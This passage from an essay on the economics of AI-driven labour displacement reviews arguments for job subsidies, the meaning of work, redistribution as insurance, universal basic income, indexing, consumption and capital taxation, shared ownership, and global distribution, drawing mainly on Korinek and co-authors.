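s = {ᾱ·x̄′(ā) + [α·x′(a) − α̂·x′(â)]} / u′(c).

The first term is the externality. It multiplies ᾱ, the person's contribution to the benefits that everyone shares, by x̄′(ā), the value of a little more of those benefits. The term in square brackets is the internality, which is the true benefit to the person of a little more work minus the benefit she perceives (marked with hats). Dividing by u′(c), the value to her of an extra dollar, converts the total into money. If the total is negative, the formula gives a tax.

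Suppose again that someone has an income of 60, and that her work has an α of 0.5 but she believes it is only 0.2. She will take a job only if she can produce more than 40, although she would benefit from one if she could produce more than 25. With no externality, the formula gives a subsidy of 0.3 × 50 = 15 on her first hours, measured at the full-time rate, which equals the difference between the two thresholds. The factor of 50 comes from 1/u′(c), which grows as people get richer, so a rich society would have to pay more to correct the same mistake.

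The formula is only as useful as its inputs, which nobody has measured. The externalities could be large. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) lists social organisation, democratic stability and income distribution among the challenges that an end to labour scarcity would pose. Firms would not consider these effects when deciding which jobs to automate. But Korinek and Juelfs point out that people disagree widely about what work does for society, and that there may be better ways to get the same benefits. For instance, paying for clubs might be a better way to reduce loneliness than paying for jobs.

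### The disagreement over meaning

Korinek and Stiglitz gave a different answer in 2017. In a short passage without a formal model, they argued that if work gives people meaning as a separate benefit, subsidising jobs is better than giving grants. This does not follow by the logic of the 2022 paper, because meaning is a private benefit that a person who values it will take into account when choosing whether to work. If she is given money, she can still work for the meaning, or stop if she finds it elsewhere. In slides from 2023, Korinek and Juelfs warn that proposals to preserve work often don't explain why it should be preserved and may reflect a bias towards the status quo.

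The later argument is more careful, but it assumes that anyone who wants a job can have one at whatever wage her work is worth. The 2017 paper explains why wages may not fall that far. Suppose a man would happily work for two dollars an hour because he enjoys the company of coworkers, his work is worth two dollars, and the minimum wage is ten. He gets neither the job nor the company. A grant would not change that, but a subsidy to the employer would. So there is a case for job subsidies, but it rests on the lack of jobs and would apply equally to someone who wanted the work for any other reason. The subsidy might also defeat its purpose if people found no meaning in a job that existed only to keep them busy.

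Korinek has become more sceptical that work is special in this respect. In the interview *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI* (Pethokoukis, 2022), he called the idea of work as an ultimate source of meaning "largely a social construct" that arose because people had to work to survive. He compared work to farming, which once occupied most people and now employs about two percent, without anyone feeling worse off. But most people who left the farms went into other jobs, so the comparison is weak evidence about life with no job at all.

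Meaning is hard to discuss partly because the word covers so much. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) calls it "an inconsistently defined and used term". At *Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 Brookings panel that Korinek moderated, the economist Daniel Susskind said that proposals for basic incomes and job guarantees often rest on tacit assumptions about how work and meaning are related.

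### Evidence from job loss and retirement

Korinek and Juelfs cite a survey of the research by Jennie Brand, who found that people who lose their jobs suffer declines in mental and physical health, withdrawal from social life, disrupted families and worse school results among their children. Retirement also ends work, yet Raquel Fonseca and colleagues found that on average it makes people happier. Korinek and Juelfs conclude that the social setting matters a great deal. Retirement is seen as a well-earned rest, and retired people have customs and institutions that suit their lives. A society without work could perhaps give everyone something similar.

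Unemployed and retired people are both poor guides to a society where nobody works. People who lose a job today also lose income and standing while most of those around them keep working, so their experience probably makes life without work look worse than it would be if everyone shared it. Retired people's experience probably makes it look better, because they usually have savings or a pension and can look back on a career, which a 20-year-old who will never have a job cannot do.

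In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, University of Michigan economist Betsey Stevenson finds that life satisfaction rises steadily with the logarithm of income, both within and between countries, but a sense of purpose does not. Across 132 countries, people in poorer countries were more likely to feel that their lives had meaning, though this difference disappears after accounting for religion. In a Japanese government survey, volunteering and community life mattered much more than income for *ikigai*, the sense that life is worth living. Stevenson also cites research in which lower-income workers gained a sense of purpose when they retired.

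Ford School's *Stevenson* (2026) quotes her as saying that the idea that work delivers meaning "is not what's happening for most American workers". The comparison between countries only weakly supports this. It shows that money does not buy purpose, but people in poor countries work too, so it cannot separate the effect of work from that of income. The retirement finding is more relevant, although it concerns older people who have already worked for decades.

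Her historical example is more informative. In 1965 American mothers spent 32 hours a week on housework, despite washing machines and vacuum cleaners, because standards of cleanliness had risen along with the technology. As the work became less necessary, many women felt that it no longer had a purpose. Some found purpose in education or civic life, but many took paid jobs, and women's participation in the labour force rose from under a third to 60 percent. People could not turn to paid work in this way if machines could do those jobs too.

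In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, Ioana Marinescu, a labour economist at the University of Pennsylvania, is less confident that people would adapt. She cites evidence that losing a job raises the risk of death, and a guaranteed-income trial suggesting that extra money alone does not necessarily improve well-being in the long run. She also takes up the philosopher John Danaher's worries that when machines do the work, people may lose the sense that their actions make a difference in the world and may have fewer chances to do something of value for others.

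Marinescu warns that a world without work could harm well-being if social norms do not change and no incentive like wages encourages people to pursue what makes their lives worthwhile. In the 2022 model's terms, this would be an internality, meaning that people left to themselves might do less than is good for them. That would justify some encouragement, though perhaps as much for volunteering or study as for paid work.

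Korinek and Juelfs expect people to adjust slowly to a life without jobs, because parents have taught their children for generations that hard work is a virtue. A new generation may have to grow up before people fully accept such a life. Until then, they write, it may be desirable for governments to support jobs for those who want them. This is close to Korinek and Stiglitz's position on the transition.

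## How people would get an income when wages no longer support them

The typical American family's wealth would cover only about two years of its income, and nearly half of families own no shares, even through a fund. If machines drove wages below the cost of living and governments did nothing, most people would soon run out of money. Korinek and Juelfs say this outcome would be "incredibly cruel", even though economists could still call it efficient.

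### Redistribution as missing insurance

Korinek and Stiglitz argue in their 2017 paper that redistribution can make the economy more efficient. They imagine people who do not yet know whether they will be workers or innovators, and who can insure one another against the effects of AI. People usually defend redistribution as fair, and accept that it makes the economy somewhat less efficient.

Suppose AI will leave half of people with an income of 20 and the other half with 180. With the logarithmic utility of the earlier examples, each person would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed income of 60. If they agree in advance that the winners will compensate the losers, they can all have 100. The payments from innovators to workers would be an insurance payout. Nobody can buy such insurance, so taxes and benefits have to provide it.

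Korinek and Stiglitz give several reasons why there is no market for insuring workers against AI. Workers' ancestors would have had to buy the policy before anyone had thought of AI, because the premium becomes expensive once the danger is real. It is also hard to write a contract about a technology nobody has invented. The natural sellers are the innovators, who know more about future technology than the buyers do. And innovators who had promised all their gains to others would have little reason to innovate.

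The last problem affects taxes as much as insurance. Korinek and Stiglitz reply that a tax need not take everything, and that Bill Gates would have worked almost as hard if he had expected to lose half of his returns above $10bn. That is plausible for a founder, but less so for an investor who backs a hundred companies and relies on one enormous success to pay for the failures.

### When compensation can leave everyone better off

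Suppose an innovation raises its owners' income by $50bn and lowers workers' pay by $30bn. If transferring money cost nothing, the owners could give workers $30bn and still be $20bn ahead. In practice, some of the value is lost because taxes discourage work and investment. If a fifth of each dollar is lost, the owners have to give up $37.5bn to compensate workers fully, which leaves them $12.5bn ahead. If half is lost, they have to give up $60bn, which is more than they gained, so no transfer can leave both groups better off. Korinek and Stiglitz think it is rational for workers who cannot expect compensation to oppose the technology.

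When markets function badly, it can be impossible to compensate those who lose from an innovation, even if redistribution is free, because the innovation can shrink total income and leave no gain to share. In Korinek and Stiglitz's account, this happened in the Great Depression.

Korinek and Stiglitz expect that workers who lose income to AI can be compensated, though they can't entirely rule out cases where this isn't possible. In their model, the wages that workers lose go as a windfall to people who already owned capital or land, so a tax could return the money without leaving those owners worse off than before. Governments can also change the rules that affect who gains, for example by shortening patents so that prices fall sooner, although this may slow innovation.

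### From targeted benefits to a basic income

Korinek and Juelfs would start from existing welfare systems, which target the people who need money most, and remove their work requirements. They also want governments to create a small universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone regardless of income or employment. It would grow automatically as labour's share of income fell. Ideally, it would eventually reach every person in the world.

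While most people still work, benefits also raise wages, because people with another source of income work less and labour becomes scarcer. The person in the earlier example, who could produce 40 and has no other income, works 62.5 percent of the time and consumes 25. Suppose everyone is like her, and the full-time wage rises by 4 for every ten percentage points that people cut from their working time. A benefit of 10 would reduce working time to 50 percent and raise the wage to 45. She would earn 22.5 and consume 32.5. She would have earned 20 for the same working time at the old wage, so the higher wage makes up half of the 5 she would otherwise lose by working less. Korinek and Juelfs add that people who are less desperate for money can hold out for better working conditions.

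Their proof of this effect holds the number of machines fixed. If firms could rent a machine that did her job for 40, they would rent it rather than pay her 45, and the wage would stay where it was. The effect is therefore a good argument for generous benefits today, but it disappears as machines become close substitutes for people, when workers would need it most.

The case for targeting payments weakens over time as more people need support. In 2022, Korinek and Juelfs estimated that paying every American $1,000 a month would use up almost all the revenue of the US federal government. Paying only those in need would cost a tenth as much if they were one in ten of the population, but would save only a tenth if they were nine in ten. Officials would still have to check everyone's income, and income from capital is much harder to establish than wages. A universal payment also spares people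 the stigma of proving that they are poor.

### What indexing would do

Korinek and Juelfs suggest tying the UBI to the growth of non-labour income, which rises both when the economy grows and when labour's share of it falls. In the extreme 2030 scenario, where non-labour income ends about 81 percent above its path without AI, a payment that would have been $1,000 would be about $1,810. It would take the same fraction of non-labour income as before, so the government would not have to raise the tax rate each time the payment grew.

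The rule determines how fast the payment grows, but whether people can live on it also depends on where it starts. Suppose output is $90,000 per person, roughly as in the United States, and the UBI starts at $1,200 a year, which is one-thirtieth of non-labour income. If output then triples and labour's share falls to zero, the payment rises to $9,000, which would leave a person with no wages poor in an economy that produced $270,000 per head. A UBI that started at $12,000 would rise to $90,000 under the same conditions, but it would take a third of all non-labour income from the first day.

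This makes starting with a small payment riskier than it looks. Korinek and Juelfs have good reasons to start small while targeted benefits work better, but the government would eventually have to raise the payment well beyond the index, and would then face the political fight that automatic indexing was supposed to avoid.

### Should people have to work for the money?

Many proposals for a basic income would require something in return. Korinek and Juelfs cite Daniel Susskind and the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who suggest that recipients contribute to the social good, for instance through public works. Subsidies such as the US Earned Income Tax Credit, which goes only to people with earnings, have a similar effect. A government could also penalize companies that don't hire a certain number of people for every million dollars of profit.

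Korinek and Juelfs reject such conditions in the long run. As with work subsidies, only externalities or internalities could justify them. People disagree about what those are, so a work requirement lets some members of society impose their idea of a good life on others. Korinek and Juelfs also see no inefficiency when someone quits a job after receiving a UBI, because quitting shows that she worked only out of financial need.

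This last argument is incomplete for an economy that still taxes wages. Someone who quits a $40,000 job stops paying tax on it, and other people have to make up the difference, which she has no reason to take into account. The lost revenue gives today's governments a reason to encourage work even if work does nothing for friendship or political stability. But this reason weakens as labour income shrinks, so it supports work incentives now but not in the world Korinek and Juelfs mainly consider. A work requirement in that world would also force governments to invent jobs that machines could do better.

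### Who would pay

Governments raise much of their revenue from wages, which would be shrinking just as more people needed help. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of output:

(1 − α) / [1 + ε(1 − α)],

where α is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is the labour share, and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when their take-home pay falls. The table applies the formula with ε at 0.5.

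| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 45% | 82% | 37% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

All US taxes together raise about 25 percent of output. With these numbers, a labour tax alone could not raise that much once the labour share fell below about 29 percent, however high the rate.

Korinek and Lockwood would move towards taxing consumption. A 50 percent tax on purchases takes a third of what people spend, whether the money comes from wages, shares or savings. It therefore has the same effect as a one-third tax on wages combined with a one-off levy of a third on existing wealth. As long as the rate stays constant, people gain nothing by spending sooner, so the tax does not discourage saving, unlike a tax on the ordinary return to capital. If the government pays everyone an equal share of the revenue, the rich pay far more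 than they get back.

If nobody earns labour income, a consumption tax cannot discourage work. In the model, the government could then raise the tax without limit and make everyone's consumption almost equal. Korinek and Lockwood do not recommend this, because people would evade very high taxes or make more things at home. If such problems keep the consumption tax low, they accept some tax on ordinary capital income as a second-best solution. The levy on existing wealth also has a drawback, because it would fall on pensioners who had already paid income tax on the money they saved.

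As in the 2017 model, taxes on land and other things in fixed supply are attractive because they don't reduce the supply. Korinek and Lockwood extend the idea to radio spectrum, satellite orbits, unique datasets and monopoly profits. In practice, it is hard to distinguish these rents from the normal return on investment. A large profit may only compensate investors for the risk of failure, and they will build less if they expect the government to tax every success as a windfall.

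Korinek and Lockwood argue that a tax on factory robots discourages useful investment, whereas a tax on robot cleaning that a household buys is simply a consumption tax. For the same reason, they would tax consumers' use of tokens, the units of text that AI models process, but not companies' use.

They also consider a later stage in which AI systems own the capital and reinvest most of what they produce, leaving little human consumption to tax. Governments would then have to tax the capital itself, but taxing more now would leave less capital to grow. In the simplest version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4 percent. With different assumptions about how willing people are to wait, and capital growing by 20 percent a year, it is about 11 percent. They assume that a government could still collect taxes from entities that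 owned all the capital.

### Owning part of the machines

A society could make everyone an owner of AI instead of taxing its owners. Universal Basic Capital would give each person shares in AI companies, while a sovereign wealth fund would hold shares on the public's behalf. A windfall clause would commit a company in advance to sharing exceptionally large profits. Korinek and Juelfs mention a proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to require large corporations to give shares to a public fund that would pay every citizen annually.

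Shares work as insurance in a way that a fixed benefit doesn't, because their payments should rise with profits if AI replaces most workers. They pay little if AI stalls, but wages also hold up in that case. A government that has to buy the shares faces the same problem as a worker who tries to insure against AI today, which is that share prices already include much of the gain once investors expect an AI boom. The insurance is much better value if the government acts early or gets the shares without paying for them.

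Epoch AI, a research group, compares such schemes by how much control citizens get over the capital. Under a UBI they have very little. A later government could cut the payment, and people with no wages or property could do little beyond voting against it. Someone who owns shares outright is better protected against such cuts, but can sell the shares or invest badly and end up with nothing. A fund that pays people dividends on a stake they cannot sell avoids that risk, but gives them less control than outright ownership.

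### Steering technology towards workers

Governments could also try to keep wages from falling. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz propose taxing technologies that replace workers, so that firms put more effort into technologies that make workers more productive. They acknowledge that this would hold back some useful machines. But a small tax would stop only machines that were barely worth building, and the gain to workers would be larger than the loss. This makes steering technology worthwhile when ordinary redistribution is costly.

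Korinek and Lockwood explain that steering innovation to raise wages becomes ineffective once labour has lost most of its value. If workers receive 60 percent of income, raising wages by a tenth gives them an extra 6 percent of output. If they receive 5 percent, the same raise gives them half a percent, and a government could do more for them with a modest tax. Steering innovation towards making the things people consume cheaper remains useful, since that helps them whatever the source of their income.

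### How much redistribution AI would require

Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, thinks the need for compensation is smaller than many people assume. Workers can get a smaller share of a larger economy without becoming poorer, as total pay in the extreme 2030 scenario shows. Tabarrok extended the three scenarios to ten years and found that only the modest one required a net transfer to workers as a group, because AI lowers their share in that scenario without adding much growth.

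This is less reassuring the further the labour share falls. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), in which Tabarrok introduces the underlying paper, starts from 2 percent annual growth and a 60 percent labour share without AI. If the share fell to 45 percent over ten years, the economy would have to grow about 5 percent a year to keep total pay on its old path. If it fell to 20 percent, growth would have to reach about 14 percent a year. If machines could do every job while land stayed scarce, as in the 2017 model, wages would fall even as the economy grew.

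Total pay also hides large losses for some workers. In the extreme scenario, restoring the lost pay of cognitive occupations would take about 9 percent of GDP, which Korinek and colleagues consider unprecedented as compensation for technological change. Tabarrok makes three replies:

- Much of the adjustment can happen as accountants retire and young people choose nursing instead, though Tabarrok admits that this would not help much by 2030.
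- Moving taxes from wages to consumption would help workers without new spending. At a labour share of 45 percent, each dollar moved would save them 55 cents.
- Governments have found large sums before. US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid slave owners roughly 5 percent of GDP when it abolished slavery.

The tax proposal fits well with Korinek and Lockwood's, but the 55 cents assumes that workers do 45 percent of the spending. If capital owners saved much of their income, workers' share would be higher and the relief smaller. The historical examples are weaker because both payments were temporary, whereas displaced workers might need support every year, and Britain's went to a wealthy group with allies in Parliament. Britain's payment shows that a state can find the money, but not that it will do so for people who have lost their economic power.

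Korinek and Juelfs judge policies mainly by how they affect people's welfare. Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies in *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute. Besides welfare, they consider whether a policy gives people agency and democratic power, whether it would work in different scenarios, and whether governments could implement it. Democratic power matters especially for a UBI because a government might withdraw the payment, a possibility that Korinek and Juelfs's welfare model leaves out.

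A separate Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses automated agents to assess 24 policies and favours a negative income tax, together with targeted industrial policy. Under such a tax, the government tops up low incomes and withdraws the money gradually as people earn more. The effect is similar to that of a UBI. Someone who earns $20,000, receives a UBI of $10,000 and pays a 25 percent tax ends up $5,000 ahead, and a negative income tax could pay her the $5,000 directly. The negative income tax would move less money, but officials would have to know her income, which Korinek and Juelfs expect to become harder as more income comes from capital.

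### Political obstacles and countries without AI

Basic income has had supporters across the political spectrum. In 1968, 1,200 economists urged Congress to adopt something like it, and Milton Friedman, a leading free-market economist, favoured the idea too. President Nixon's version failed because of worries that it was poorly targeted. Brookings reports that by 2026 American politicians and candidates were proposing token taxes, public wealth funds and more generous unemployment insurance. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* includes basic income and shared ownership among the options if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, though the company is less certain about the right answers in that case.

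Korinek and Stiglitz see a deeper obstacle in the incentives of owners. During the Industrial Revolution, owners benefited when the state educated workers, because they needed skilled people. Owners of sufficiently intelligent machines would not need them, and could use their growing wealth to resist taxes. They would all benefit from sharing enough to avoid a revolt, but each would prefer the others to pay. This supports Korinek and Juelfs's advice to set up the institutions early, while employers still need workers and strikes still cost them money.

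Most countries could not replace lost wages with their own taxes. If a few American and Chinese companies owned the machines, a poor country might lose its export jobs while the profits went abroad. Indexing a UBI to the country's own non-labour income would achieve little, because that income might not grow. People there would also have less time to adjust, since their wages are already closer to subsistence and their savings are smaller.

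This is why Korinek and Juelfs want a basic income that covers the whole world. Giving $100 a year to each of the 7.9 billion people alive in 2022 would have cost $790bn, about as much as the ten most profitable corporations earned in 2021. The payments would make a real difference to the poorest, but no institution can raise that much money across borders, keep a register of everyone on Earth or ensure that autocrats pass the payments on. Korinek and Juelfs hope that the companies and countries that benefit most will share their gains through philanthropy and development aid. Both are voluntary, so people in countries without AI would depend on the generosity of foreign owners and of governments they cannot vote for.
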